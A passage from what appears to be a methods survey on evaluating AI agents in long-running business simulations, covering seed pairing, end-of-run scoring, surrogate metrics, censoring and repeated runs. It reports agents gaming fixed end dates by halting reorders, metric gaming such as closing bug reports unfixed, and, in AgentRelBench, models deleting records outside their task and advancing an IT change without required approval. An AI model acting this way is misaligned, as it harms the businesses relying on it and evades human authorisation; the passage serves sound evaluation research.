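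Separate generators for each component, as in CEO-Bench, limit the problem, but numbers can still shift within a component. Buffalo and colleagues instead compute each random number from the seed and the event's identity:

U = g(seed, event)

Here g is a function that always returns the same number for the same inputs, so the size of client 4's order on day 12 is computed from the same random number in both branches, whatever happened earlier.

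The designer has to decide which random events count as the same in the original run and the replay. Suppose a truck was late in the original run, and the agent switches suppliers in the replay. If the delay is tied to the day, as with a closed road, the new supplier's truck is also delayed, but if it is tied to the supplier, the new truck gets a different random number.

In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) measured the benefit of pairing in a simulated economy, comparing learned tax policies with and without a basic income. Over 22 shared seeds, the correlations between paired outcomes ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one comparison, the basic income lowered a measure of wealth inequality by 0.039. The 95% interval for the change ran from −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing, and from −0.097 to +0.018 when Sharma treated the same runs as independent.

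Correlations that high are unlikely with language-model agents. Sharma's seeds controlled all the randomness, including the randomness in learning, but a simulator's seed doesn't control the model's outputs. In *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) trained a small model to use office tools that failed at random. The environment's random events explained 33% to 38% of the variance in reward before training and 44% to 53% afterwards, but Sakib had chosen the faults so that luck would matter. If two branches had a correlation of 0.4, the evaluator in the example above would need 120 pairs, which is a useful reduction but far less than tenfold.

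### A wholesale business with three hidden conditions

SMB Bench, the wholesale simulator from *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, isolates causes both by replaying runs and by running the same business under different hidden rules to see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

The agent buys fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler over 90 days. The business sells 18 to 20 perishable products to walk-in shoppers and to six restaurant and catering clients. The agent starts a new conversation every morning and keeps only its notebook from earlier days. It can search the company's records, compare suppliers' offers and place orders. It can also switch on "shortfall cover", which buys missing goods locally at about 2.5 times the wholesale price so that a client still gets a full delivery.

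Empty shelves create a trap, because the records show sales and not the demand the shop failed to meet. An agent that relies on sales figures may therefore keep ordering too little. Shortfall cover uses up cash that the agent could have spent on stock. What happens after a short delivery depends on the hidden condition:

| Condition | What happens |
|---|---|
| Normal | Clients keep ordering as before |
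| Customer loss | Clients order less, and three weeks of 10% shortfalls cost two-thirds of their volume |
| Supplier shock | Clients react in the same way, and from day 21 the cheapest supplier is late or cancels more often |

Six businesses, each under three conditions, make 18 tasks. Everything the agent can see on day 0 is identical in all three conditions. An agent that always buys cover from the start will buy it in the normal condition too, so the researchers won't mistake its habit for a response to falling orders.

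Three reference policies serve as baselines. The fixed buying rule bases its orders on the last 14 days of sales, corrected for empty shelves, and never adapts. The scripted expert adds wholesalers' practices, such as combining orders and covering all clients from day 0. The third policy has access to information about the future. Profit is the change in the business's value over the quarter, including a deduction for future orders lost from dissatisfied clients.

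| Policy or model | Average profit per quarter |
|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | $16,923 |
| Scripted expert | $10,795 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 |
| Fixed buying rule | $6,412 |
| GPT-6 Luna (lowest of 16 models) | −$8,667 |

Three of the 16 models beat the fixed buying rule on average, but none beat it in every run. On the 12 tasks with customer loss or supplier shock, the interval for Claude Fable 5.2's margin over the rule includes zero, so its lead there is uncertain.

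### Noticing a problem and acting on it

The researchers read the notes and reasoning of nine models in 323 quarters where clients reacted to short deliveries. In 69 quarters (21.4%), the agent wrote that falling orders were linked to its own earlier shortfalls. In 12 of those (3.7% of all 323), it also extended cover to all six clients within three mornings of that note. Grok 4.7 recorded the link in 26 runs but never acted that quickly.

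The 3.7% figure makes the agents look worse than they were, because the 323 quarters include some where the agent had protected its clients early. Gemini 4 Argon covered every client by day 14, so it had little left to notice or correct. The agent also acted promptly in 17% of the 69 quarters with a written link, which is still low.

Ordering followed a similar pattern. After broccoli ran out seven days in a row, GPT-6 Astra noted the shortage and planned a modest increase. Broccoli then ran out on nine of the next ten days. All nine models bought 5% to 42% less produce than the fixed rule, and runs with smaller purchases earned less. That correlation alone doesn't prove that buying more would have helped, since an agent in financial trouble might buy less because it has no cash.

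For the restocking replays, the researchers took 50 cases in which GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had written a note calling for more stock after a product had been unavailable for at least a quarter of a week's opening hours. The agents had raised their orders in only 8 of the 50. When the researchers replayed the episodes with the larger orders the notes called for, the business's value at the end of the quarter rose by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales. So these agents had often identified a profitable change and failed to make it. The result covers only two models and products that had already run short, so it doesn't show that larger orders would generally be profitable. The paper doesn't specify what made the later decisions in these replays, which could affect the size of the gain.

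The matched conditions are most useful for testing whether agents adapt during a run. Between day 14 and day 88, Claude Fable 5.1 raised the share of client orders under cover by 13.2 percentage points in customer-loss quarters and by 25.6 points in normal quarters, so the rise in customer-loss quarters is not evidence that it learned from losing customers. Across the nine models, the rise averaged 1.5 points more in customer-loss quarters than in normal ones, and no model's 95% interval for the difference was entirely above zero.

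Some agents may still have adapted. The intervals are wide (GPT-6.1 Sol's runs from −2.8 to +17.9 points), and the comparison leaves out anything an agent learned before day 14. In one run, Gemini 4 Argon covered two of its six clients on day 2, which in effect set up a controlled experiment. By day 10 the four uncovered clients had roughly halved their orders while the covered two had not, and that morning it extended cover to all six.

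### The same morning, four different endings

SMB Bench can restore any morning by re-executing the earlier days, and all continuations then face the same random events. The researchers used this to train Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, by letting it continue from mornings in other models' runs. They report four continuations from day 60 of one supplier-shock quarter:

| Continuation | Ordered on days 60–62 | Later shortfalls | Profit for the quarter |
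|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,364 kg | 19.4 kg | −$2,725 |
| 2 | 956 kg | 29.5 kg | −$2,883 |
| 3 | 667 kg | 109.7 kg | −$3,725 |
| 4 | 642 kg | 60.0 kg | −$3,737 |

The continuations with larger early orders did better, but the early orders weren't the only difference. In the third continuation, the agent switched off cover for some clients, and in the fourth it ran short of cash. To isolate the effect of the early orders, an evaluator would have to fix them at two levels and run many continuations from each.

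These four profits have a standard deviation of about $540. If that spread is typical and each branch is continued once, the difference in profit between the branches has a standard deviation of about $760 from the model's choices alone. Among 60 harmless decisions tested this way, the largest apparent effect would typically be about $1,800. A decision picked out by such a search therefore needs a second test with fresh continuations.

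The model's randomness is also hard to remove. Shah notes that hosted models can give different answers to the same input even at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimise randomness. One reason is that the provider's servers process requests in batches of varying size. A model that runs locally, handles one request at a time and uses a fixed seed can repeat its outputs exactly.

### Losses without a single cause

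Suppose a client leaves, at a cost of $10,000, because the agent ordered too little stock and had also switched off cover. Correcting either decision in a replay saves the full $10,000, so the two effects add up to twice the loss. If instead either mistake alone would have driven the client away, correcting only one saves nothing, so each looks harmless when tested separately.

Shah divides the responsibility with the Shapley value, a method from game theory. Let v be the amount saved by correcting a set of mistakes. For mistakes A and B, the share of A is

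φ(A) = ½[v(A) − v(none)] + ½[v(A and B) − v(B)]

This averages what correcting A first adds and what correcting it second adds. In both examples, each mistake gets $5,000. The shares always add up to the total, but the equal split is a convention for dividing blame, not a fact about the run. An evaluator deciding what to fix still needs the separate savings, which show whether one correction is enough.

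The number of combinations doubles with each additional mistake, so ten mistakes produce 1,024 combinations, and each combination needs several continuations. Shah therefore tests a random sample of orderings. In an artificial process where failure required two steps to go wrong, the method gave those steps shares of 0.44 and 0.45, and gave a third, irrelevant step almost nothing. These results were close to the known answer. Shah didn't validate the method on real agent runs, where nobody knows the correct shares.

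Some failures have no decisive action. Naagarajan and Streif examined 596 failed runs on customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Using replay, they found only 66 (11.1%) in which a change by the agent made the correct final state unreachable. In most of the others, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human when it could still have completed the task.

An agent in a persistent environment can repeat this kind of omission for months. The buyers in SMB Bench ordered too little on many mornings, so correcting a single morning might recover little of the loss. To measure the habit's effect, the evaluator has to change the rule the agent follows over a longer period, for instance by setting a minimum stock level from day 20 onwards.

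### When the simulator's rules decide the answer

A replay shows the effect of a decision under the simulator's rules. Oro AI's researchers fitted walk-in demand to public retail data, but they wrote the rules for how clients react to short deliveries themselves. They also kept only 18 of 42 candidate tasks, rejecting mechanisms that did too little damage. SMB Bench therefore can't show how often delayed consequences matter in ordinary wholesale work.

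A change in the rules can reverse a conclusion. While developing instructions for Qwen3.8-27B on one business, the researchers added two at once: cover all clients from day 0, and keep stock low enough to sell before its price drops. Average profit rose by $10,616 in customer-loss quarters and fell by $9,346 in normal ones. Each average comes from only a few quarters, but the reversal makes sense because cover is expensive and pays off mainly when clients would otherwise order less. Before advising a real wholesaler, an evaluator could repeat the replay with weaker and stronger client reactions and report when cover stops being worth its price.

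## Scoring consequences that appear after the run ends

A replay can show the consequences of a decision up to the last day of a simulation, but some appear later. When the run ends, a simulated company may still owe refunds, have customers who are about to leave, or own stock it could sell the following week. Outside simulations, a program that an agent changed in March may fail in June, long after the evaluator published the agent's score. A simulation's designer can account for later consequences by changing how the run ends, but an evaluator of real outcomes has to wait for them or predict them.

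### What a fixed end date rewards

Suppose a repair costs $1,000 and prevents $100 of losses a day for as long as the business runs. If the score is final cash, an agent with fewer than ten days left scores higher by letting the equipment decay. The same arithmetic applies to restocking shelves and answering complaints.

*CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo et al., 2026) has eight companies compete in one market for 500 days. A company's score is its cash plus the liquidation value of its stock, minus its starting value of $516,000. The score excludes brand, capacity, knowledge and unfinished projects. The largest development project costs $75,000 and takes a median of 150 days, so a company that starts one after day 350 will usually pay for it without seeing any benefit before the run ends. Knowledge in the simulator loses only about a fifth of its value in 500 days, so a project completed on day 499 could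 help the company for years if the market continued.

One company run by GPT-6 Astra set all its reorder targets to zero on day 490. Over the last ten days it bought nothing, took in $39,775 and paid $5,840 in costs. The resulting rise in cash equals about half of its final score of $68,228. It finished with 53 units in stock, so it would have had almost nothing to sell on day 501. The late cuts to operations in CEO-Bench followed the same logic.

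### Putting a value on what is left

The most common remedy is to value the whole business on the last day. Closing value is cash plus everything else the business owns, minus what it owes and any future income it has thrown away. Suppose two agents finish as follows:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | $12,000 | $10,000 |
| Saleable stock | $0 | $1,500 |
| Lost future custom | −$5,000 | $0 |
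| Closing value | $7,000 | $11,500 |

A ranks first by cash, and B ranks first by closing value. The $5,000 loss is an estimate, but A would rank first by closing value only if the true loss were below $500, so B would stay first even if the estimate were far too high. Evaluators should report such break-even points so that readers know when a change of, say, 10% in one estimate would reverse a ranking.

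SMB Bench, the wholesale simulator from *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, adjusts its scoring for both leftover stock and lost future orders. It treats purchases as assets until the business sells them or writes them off. When the run ends, it writes off any stock that isn't projected to sell before it expires. If clients have reduced their orders because of earlier short deliveries, it also deducts a reserve equal to 30% of the price of the orders the business stands to lose over the next 28 days.

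For example, if a client's orders have fallen from $1,000 to $400 a week, the lost orders total $2,400 over 28 days, and the reserve is 30% of that, or $720. If orders stayed that low for a year, 30% of the lost orders would be about $9,400. The reserve therefore gives the agent a reason to look after clients until the end of the run, but it understates the harm if orders never recover.

These rules can change which run does better. In one training exercise, Qwen3.8-27B continued another model's quarter from day 80 and ordered 3,458 kg of produce in the last five days. Its profit was $6,276 after an $808 write-off for unsold stock, compared with $6,576 in the original run. Without the write-off, it would have finished ahead. The untrained model lost $13,913 in its worst test quarter, of which $4,177 was the reserve for lost customers.

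Agents still wind down under these rules. The trained model planned to buy nothing on day 89 because later arrivals would be "worthless at close". A real wholesaler would need that stock to open the next morning.

### The price of leftover stock

Benchmarks value the same stock very differently. According to *Factory-simulator* (2026), the inventory task in OR-Gym, a library of operations-research problems, gives leftover stock no value, while Vending-Bench counts it at its wholesale price. In CEO Arena it is worth about 31% of its purchase cost. *Business Arena* (2026), a simulated marketplace, uses this formula:

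final assets = cash + 0.97 × escrow + 0.97 × receivables + 0.85 × stock − payables − loans

Escrow is money the marketplace is still holding, and receivables are bills customers haven't paid yet. If each calculation values stock at its wholesale price, $10,000 of stock adds nothing to the OR-Gym score, about $3,100 in CEO Arena, $8,500 in Business Arena and $10,000 in Vending-Bench.

Each way of valuing leftover stock gives the agent a different incentive. If stock is worth nothing, the agent should sell everything before the end, even at a loss. If stock counts at full cost, the agent loses nothing by buying goods it can't sell. SMB Bench's write-off is a better rule than a fixed percentage because it depends on how much the business can expect to sell.

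Scores should also account for debts. *OutfitterBench* (2026), in which an agent rents out equipment, subtracts customers' deposits and any payments for reservations that the shop hasn't yet fulfilled. Otherwise, an agent could raise its score by taking money in the last week for rentals after the end date. Factory-simulator penalizes an agent for orders that are due but unfilled when the run ends, but not for orders due later, so the agent loses nothing by failing to prepare for those.

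Goodwill is the hardest item to price. One shortcut is to value the company at a multiple of its sales. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) adds five times the last twelve months' revenue to the closing cash and subtracts a penalty for tool calls. This credits the agent for building a larger business, but it would reward unprofitable growth in a simulator where the agent could buy sales through discounts or advertising. Each extra dollar of revenue would add $6 to the score, $1 in cash and $5 in valuation, so the agent would gain by spending anything less than $6 to get it.

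A closing value can also inflate a failed company's score. In one of CEO Arena's markets, a company run by Doubao Seed 1.8 went bankrupt on day 110 with a large stock of unsold goods. In another market with the same random seed but a different rival, Doubao's company survived until day 304. The company that failed earlier scored about $151,000 higher, and almost all of that difference came from the liquidation value of its unsold goods.

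When Yan and colleagues removed the value of leftover stock from all 216 company results, the ranking of the nine agents stayed the same. On average, an agent's leftover stock was worth less than $16,000, while average scores ranged from −$435,000 to $117,000. Yan and colleagues point out that this check can't show how the agents would have behaved under a different scoring rule, because they made their decisions under the original one. The check also still values brand and knowledge at zero, which is probably the larger omission.

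### Hiding the end date

One way to keep an agent from planning for the last month of a simulation is to end the run at random, so the agent doesn't know when that month is. If the run ends each day with probability h, a payment due in k days has an expected value of (1 − h)ᵏ times its amount. With a 1% daily chance of ending, a payment due in 30 days keeps 74% of its value, whether the agent is on day 10 or day 400.

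Random endings make run lengths vary a great deal. If a run has a 1% chance of ending each day, the average run lasts 100 days, but a quarter of runs end within the first 29. The evaluator should therefore draw a set of end dates in advance and use the same set for every agent.

The evaluator can also choose one date and keep it secret. Agents may guess it, because a quarter or a year is an obvious choice and many benchmarks publish their length. Some agents may also not use information about the horizon well. *EconEvals* (2025) told models that they would have 100 attempts at a task, and concluded that not knowing the horizon could not by itself explain why models such as Gemini 1.5 Pro explored so little. This is only weak evidence, because those models are old and exploring too little is a different fault from running down a business.

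The larger problem is that hiding the end date changes the agent's motives without correcting the score. If the run ends three weeks after an agent cuts customer support, the final balance includes the savings, but most of the unhappy customers haven't left yet.

### Letting the business run on

The evaluator can catch those departures by continuing the simulation after the agent's last day. A fixed policy, the same for every agent, takes over the business for another 90 days, for example, and the evaluator grades the result. If s is the state that the agent leaves behind, π the fixed policy and V the value of the business at the later date, the score is

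E[V | s, π]

averaged over several continuations with different random events. The simulator's own rules then determine how many customers leave and how much stock sells, so the designer doesn't have to guess a price for either. A policy made of simple rules needs no model calls, which makes the extra days cheap. GPT-5.6 Sol's best CEO-Bench company, which had shed all its customers, would have entered such a period with no subscription income.

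Continuing the simulation even briefly after the run ends helps when payments are slow. In *E-Commerce Bench*, the platform holds the revenue from a shipped order for nine days, and customers' returns arrive days after shipping. If the simulation continues until the revenue is released and the returns are processed, the score can use known amounts instead of estimates.

This method can undervalue what the agent built, because the fixed policy may not use it. CEO-Bench's reference policy, for example, never negotiates, so an agent that had spent 500 days winning large clients might get little credit for them, though a competent successor would value them highly. A longer continuation makes the score depend more on the successor's skill, but a short one misses slow damage to the company's reputation. The continuation also ends, so the policy must keep restocking and maintaining the business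 to the last day.

### Scoring the path

Evaluators can also grade what happens during the run. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* requires the company's cash to stay at or above zero at every step. *OutfitterBench* reports deliveries as a share of deliveries plus failures that were the shop's fault. Measures like these show when an agent made money while serving customers badly.

An average over the whole run can hide a collapse at the end. If an agent fills 95% of orders for 66 weeks and 45% for the last five, its average is still 91.5%. Reporting the final month separately makes the drop obvious. Average cash is a poor measure because it penalises early investment, such as Claude Fable 5's heavy spending in the first month of its best CEO-Bench run.

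Scoring the path misses damage that hasn't appeared yet, so it works best as a supplement. If the simulator has well-tested rules for customers and demand, continuing the simulation under a fixed policy seems the best default, with an itemised closing value as a useful check. If the two methods rank the agents differently, the list of items shows which estimates could be responsible.

### Predicting a real outcome

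Nobody can run a real company forward by 90 days in an hour. An evaluator who needs an answer sooner can use a surrogate, an early measurement that predicts the later outcome. A surrogate index combines several of them into one prediction. Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, define it as

Ỹ = E[Y | S, X]

Here Y is the long-run outcome, S the early measurements and X the background data. The evaluator estimates this relationship from past cases where Y is known, then applies it to new cases where only S and X are available.

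For coding agents, Y could be the number of failures a change causes within 90 days. S could include the bug reports from the first two weeks, and X the size of the project. Suppose an evaluator assigns tasks at random to two agents, and the index predicts 0.30 failures per change for one and 0.22 for the other. The evaluator can then estimate a long-run difference of 0.08 failures per change after two weeks, instead of waiting 90 days to count the failures.

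Yang and colleagues tested the method on about 45,000 digital subscribers to *The Boston Globe*, some of whom received a price cut from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. They used six months of payments and reading habits to predict long-run revenue, then chose which subscribers should get a discount. Their choices performed about as well as choices based on actual long-run revenue, and better than choices based on short-term results alone.

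### When the prediction is valid

A surrogate index requires three conditions besides random assignment. One is that the agent's work affects the later outcome only through what the early measurements capture. An agent might write code that passes every test and draws no complaints for two weeks but contains a security hole that an attacker finds in the third month. None of the early measurements reflect the hole, so the index can't predict the harm. The agent's incomplete Python 3 fix in the parse_crontab project was a milder case.

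The early measurements and the outcome must also have no hidden common cause. Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024), in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, give the example of a streaming service whose subscribers differ in how much free time they have. People with more free time watch more and are also more likely to keep their subscriptions. An index that ignores this will overestimate how many more subscribers the service would keep by getting people to watch more. Similarly, a well-staffed software team closes bug reports quickly and also prevents later failures, so past data will suggest that quick closure prevents failures, even if the staffing causes both.

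In extreme cases, the surrogate improves while the long-term outcome gets worse, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. Suppose a change makes 50 loyal subscribers watch five more hours a week and 50 wavering subscribers watch one hour less. Average viewing, the surrogate, rises by two hours. If the loyal subscribers were going to stay anyway and some of the wavering ones now leave, the service has lost subscribers. Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates*, show how a company can use many past randomised experiments to correct for hidden factors that affect both the surrogate and the outcome, but few evaluators of agents have such a collection of experiments.

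Finally, the relationship found in the past cases must also hold in the new ones. An index fitted to small bug fixes may be wrong for database migrations, where a mistake can stay hidden until someone needs an old record.

### What online platforms have found

Online platforms have more experience with delayed effects than anyone who tests agents. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The experts largely agreed that the effect of a change rarely reverses between the short term and the long term. They also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate for a later outcome, which is an early measurement of that same outcome. Part of their evidence comes from Netflix, where launch decisions made after two weeks matched those made after two months in 95% of cases.

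The 95% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions on day 14 with results on day 63 across 200 tests with 1,098 test arms. When the prediction favoured a launch, the day-63 result did too 79% of the time, and the prediction missed 35% of the changes that qualified for launch on the day-63 results. These figures imply that only about 10% of arms qualified, so never launching anything would have matched about 90% of the decisions. The comparison also favours the prediction because the 63-day average being predicted includes the first 14 days.

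The early predictions were still useful, because they never favoured a launch that turned out to be significantly harmful. Zhang and colleagues estimate that Netflix would need about 53% more two-week tests to make up for the missed launches, but the shorter cycle could allow up to four times as many.

Sigerson and colleagues also list cases where the early result pointed the wrong way:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
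|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | People spent less time on the site | After a year, they spent more time than the control group |
| Facebook removed some quality signals, such as clickbait detection, from its ranking | After one month, activity was higher by most measures | After two years, activity was lower |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, it was higher than in the comparison group |
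| Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant | Users put more effort into refining their searches | Users came back less often |

All four changes affected quality, and users seem to respond slowly to quality. The experts also warned about pricing tests and about games that push players hard to spend money.

### Why agents may be different

Agent evaluations largely test the quality of the agent's work, so early results may reverse more often than on a typical web platform. For example, a careless coding agent could finish more tasks in its first month than a careful one, then fall behind as its mistakes accumulate.

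Platforms can also learn from many similar experiments. The workshop's participants generally agreed that a surrogate index works well only for experiments of the same class, and that an index for changes to notifications could mislead when applied to changes in ranking. Each new model or harness may be a new class. An index based only on experiments also needs at least as many long-run experiments as it has components, so an evaluator with five long deployments on record can't reliably combine ten early signs.

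An agent may learn to improve the early measurement without improving the later outcome it is meant to predict. One participant described a platform that finds a link between activity on day 7 and day 60, then sends users a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60. Similarly, a coding agent scored on the number of open bug reports could learn to close reports without fixing the bugs.

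The agent also usually stays in use after the early measurements end. Sigerson and colleagues note that a permanent change to a service keeps affecting people after the test, which breaks the standard assumptions behind surrogates. An agent's behaviour can drift as its memory and surroundings change, so two good weeks are weak evidence that it won't make a mistake in week ten.

Netflix looks for small average effects across many members, but in agent evaluation a rare disaster, such as a deleted database, may matter more. An index that predicts averages well can miss that kind of disaster.

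Even a few long-run experiments are valuable, because they show whether the early predictions are correct. An evaluator who can follow only some deployments for six months should choose them at random. If people stop every deployment that looks bad in its first week, the record will contain only the ones that started well. The workshop's participants reported this problem on their own platforms, where teams tend to end tests early when the effects are very large.

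### Cases that leave before the end

In a long follow-up, some cases drop out before the evaluator learns how they turned out, for example because a client cancels a contract or a company stops sharing its logs. Statisticians call this censoring. The evaluator knows that the agent's change was still working when last checked, but not what happened afterwards.

Suppose an agent makes 100 changes to live software, and the evaluator wants to know how many fail within 90 days. By day 30, ten have failed. Forty of the others then leave observation, and ten of the remaining 50 fail by day 90. Three calculations give three different failure rates:

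| Method | Calculation | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rate | 20 failures out of 100 changes | 20% |
| Fully followed cases only | 20 failures out of 60 changes | 33% |
| Kaplan–Meier estimate | 1 − (0.90 × 0.80) | 28% |

The raw failure rate counts all 40 missing changes as successes, so it is too low if any of them failed later. Using only the 60 changes with a known outcome probably gives a rate that is too high, because it keeps every early failure but drops 40 changes that had already survived for 30 days.

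The Kaplan–Meier estimate uses each change for as long as the evaluator could observe it. It multiplies the chances of surviving each period:

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the number of failures at time i, and nᵢ is the number of changes still under observation just before then. In the example, 90% of changes survive the first 30 days, and 80% of those still under observation survive the next 60. The chance of surviving both periods is 72%, so the estimated failure rate is 28%. This is equivalent to assuming that the 40 missing changes failed at the same 20% rate as the 50 that stayed under observation, which adds eight failures.

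That assumption, called uninformative censoring, is that the changes lost on day 30 had the same later risk as those still tracked. It would hold if 40 contracts happened to expire on that date. If the clients left because the software was already behaving oddly, the true rate is probably higher. For example, if half of the missing changes had failed, the rate would be 40%. Without any assumption about the missing changes, the rate could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. The evaluator can narrow this range by tracing a random sample of the missing cases, even if tracing all 40 is too expensive.

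If the 100 changes are independent, random variation also gives the 28% estimate a standard error of about 5.6 percentage points. Most of this error comes from the 50 changes that stayed under observation, so losing track of changes makes the result less precise even when it causes no bias.

If a client replaces the agent's code on day 30, that code can no longer fail. An evaluator who treats it as censored is estimating how often the changes would fail if everyone kept them, which may be the right measure for comparing two agents' work. To tell a client how many failures to expect, the evaluator should count replacement as a separate outcome.

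### Provisional scores and later grades

An evaluator can publish a score before the outcomes are complete, provided that readers can see what is missing. For the 100 changes above, a series of reports might look like this:

| Report | Estimated failures so far | Working and still under observation | Forecast for day 90 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 14 | 6% | 94 | 18% | provisional |
| Day 30 | 10% | 50 | 22% | provisional |
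| Day 90 | 28% | 40 | none | final for this window |

Evaluators should report the observation window with the score, as in "28% failed within 90 days." They should also compare agents over equal windows. If one agent's changes have been in use for 90 days and another's for only 30, evaluators can compare the two at day 30 and make the 90-day comparison once the second agent's changes have been in use that long.

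The evaluator should choose the dates for regrading before seeing any results. Otherwise, regrading will tend to follow complaints, and an agent whose users complain a lot will lose more points than an equally faulty one with patient users. Deciding in advance which later events count against the agent also helps, because a failure caused by a colleague's edit two months later may not belong in the agent's score.

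The evaluator should keep earlier scores visible after each regrading so that readers can judge the forecasts. In the table, the day-14 forecast was ten points too low and the day-30 forecast was six points too low. One such error could be chance, but if the day-30 forecasts were about six points too low for ten agents in a row, the evaluator would have good reason to revise the method. A record of how often two agents changed places between the provisional and final rankings would also be useful, since many readers will use the scores only to choose between agents.

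Netflix offers a model for this kind of record. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how the company tried several launch rules on 123 past tests before adopting a new early metric, which it had since computed for 257 tests. *PROXIMA* (2026) searches for the groups in which an existing early metric fails. For a coding agent, such a search might show that two-week forecasts are reliable for small bug fixes but far too optimistic for database migrations. The evaluator could then keep publishing early scores for the bug fixes and wait the full 90 days for the migrations.

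## How many runs are needed to detect rare damage

Following one deployment for 90 days shows only what the agent did that time. A model's outputs vary, so an agent that handles a task safely in one run may delete a customer's records in the next. An evaluator has to repeat the run to learn how often damage happens, and detecting rare damage takes far more repeats than most evaluations include.

### A year of actions, one outcome

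A simulated year may contain thousands of actions, but it produces only one final balance. Each action depends on the ones before it, so the actions are not separate tests of that balance. If an agent overspends in February, it has less stock in March, and a hundred later purchases all reflect the same mistake. Measuring how much the final balance varies requires running several complete simulated years.

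Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AhaBench*, had ten models run a simulated vending business for a year, five times each. A run ended early if the agent lost $500 or went 20 days without a successful order. Five of the models did as follows:

| Model | Average profit | 95% interval | Runs that finished the year | Average length in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | $2,884 | $2,436 to $3,332 | 5 of 5 | 365 |
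| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2,834 | $824 to $4,844 | 5 of 5 | 365 |
| Hy3 Preview | $1,555 | $670 to $2,441 | 1 of 5 | 288 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Thinking | −$499 | −$500 to −$498 | 0 of 5 | 128 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | −$499 | −$500 to −$499 | 0 of 5 | 162 |

GLM 5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 earned nearly the same on average, but their intervals imply standard deviations of about $360 and $1,620. With one run each, either model would have been almost equally likely to rank higher.

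Results on shorter tasks vary between runs too. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text.

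### Forks share their past

Forking a run at day 200 takes less compute than starting a new one, but all the forks share the first 200 days. They can't show how likely the agent was to sign a ruinous contract on day 50, because either all of them include that contract or none do. Wang and colleagues found that faults tend to enter a run early, so a late fork will often start after the decisive mistake.

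A correction for repeated runs in Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, also works for forks. If the outcomes of m forks from one snapshot have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is larger than that of m independent runs by the factor

1 + (m − 1)ρ

If the shared history accounts for half the variation in final profit, ρ is 0.5 and the factor for ten forks is 5.5, so the ten forks give about as much information about a whole run as 1.8 full runs.

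Counting repeated attempts at the same task as separate tasks makes results look far too precise. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts at each. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 independent tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, when the correct figure was 7.3. More attempts at the same 20 tasks would shrink the incorrect standard error further, even though the evaluation would still cover only 20 tasks.

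### AgentRelBench

In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) measures how consistently agents cause damage. The test, AgentRelBench, has 20 tasks in a simulated company's customer-service and IT-support systems. Each run starts with a fresh database. A fixed program then grades the run, without using a language model, by comparing all changes in the database's state with those the task permits. Khurdi tested nine models in 2,128 runs, usually with 8 or 16 attempts per task.

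In the main task, the agent is asked to reopen an incident and advance a change to the company's IT systems. The change needs an advisory board's approval, and none is on record, so the agent should reopen the incident but decline to advance the change. All nine models caused damage on this task at least once.

Khurdi counts two kinds of damage as irreversible. In the first, the agent's tools can't undo the action, as when Mistral Small 24B deleted service-agreement records outside its task in 9 of 16 runs. In the second, the agent bypasses an authorisation. Someone could return the IT change to its earlier status, but that wouldn't supply the approval the agent should have waited for.

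Bypassed authorisation includes edits to a change's text as well as to its status. With the three models Khurdi held back for confirmation, the approval task produced 20 damaging runs, and in 18 of them the agent edited text, such as the change's description or closing notes, without altering its status. Some evaluators would not call that irreversible. For Claude Opus 4.6, however, the published totals imply that at least four of the five damaging runs did alter the status.

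### What one clean run misses

Before testing the held-out models, Khurdi wrote down which results would count as confirmation. That plan did not include the two Claude models, so their results are exploratory.

| Models | Role | Model–task pairs with damage | Chance that one run shows no damage on such a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 14B, Qwen3 32B | development | 13 | 80% |
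| Mistral Small 24B, gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek V3.2 | held out, confirmatory | 5 | 57.5%, underpowered |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | exploratory | 2 | 84% and 94% |

Khurdi designated the 80% figure as primary in advance, but it comes from the models used to develop the tasks. The held-out figure doesn't confirm the rate because it is based on five pairs, fewer than the planned minimum of eight. It also falls to 49.4% if each pair is weighted by its number of damaging runs.

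The true miss rate may be higher than 80%. The development count includes only pairs in which damage appeared in at least one of eight runs, and in 8 of the 13 pairs it appeared exactly once. A pair with a 5% damage rate would show no damage in eight runs about two-thirds of the time, so the count leaves out many of the pairs whose damage is hardest to detect.

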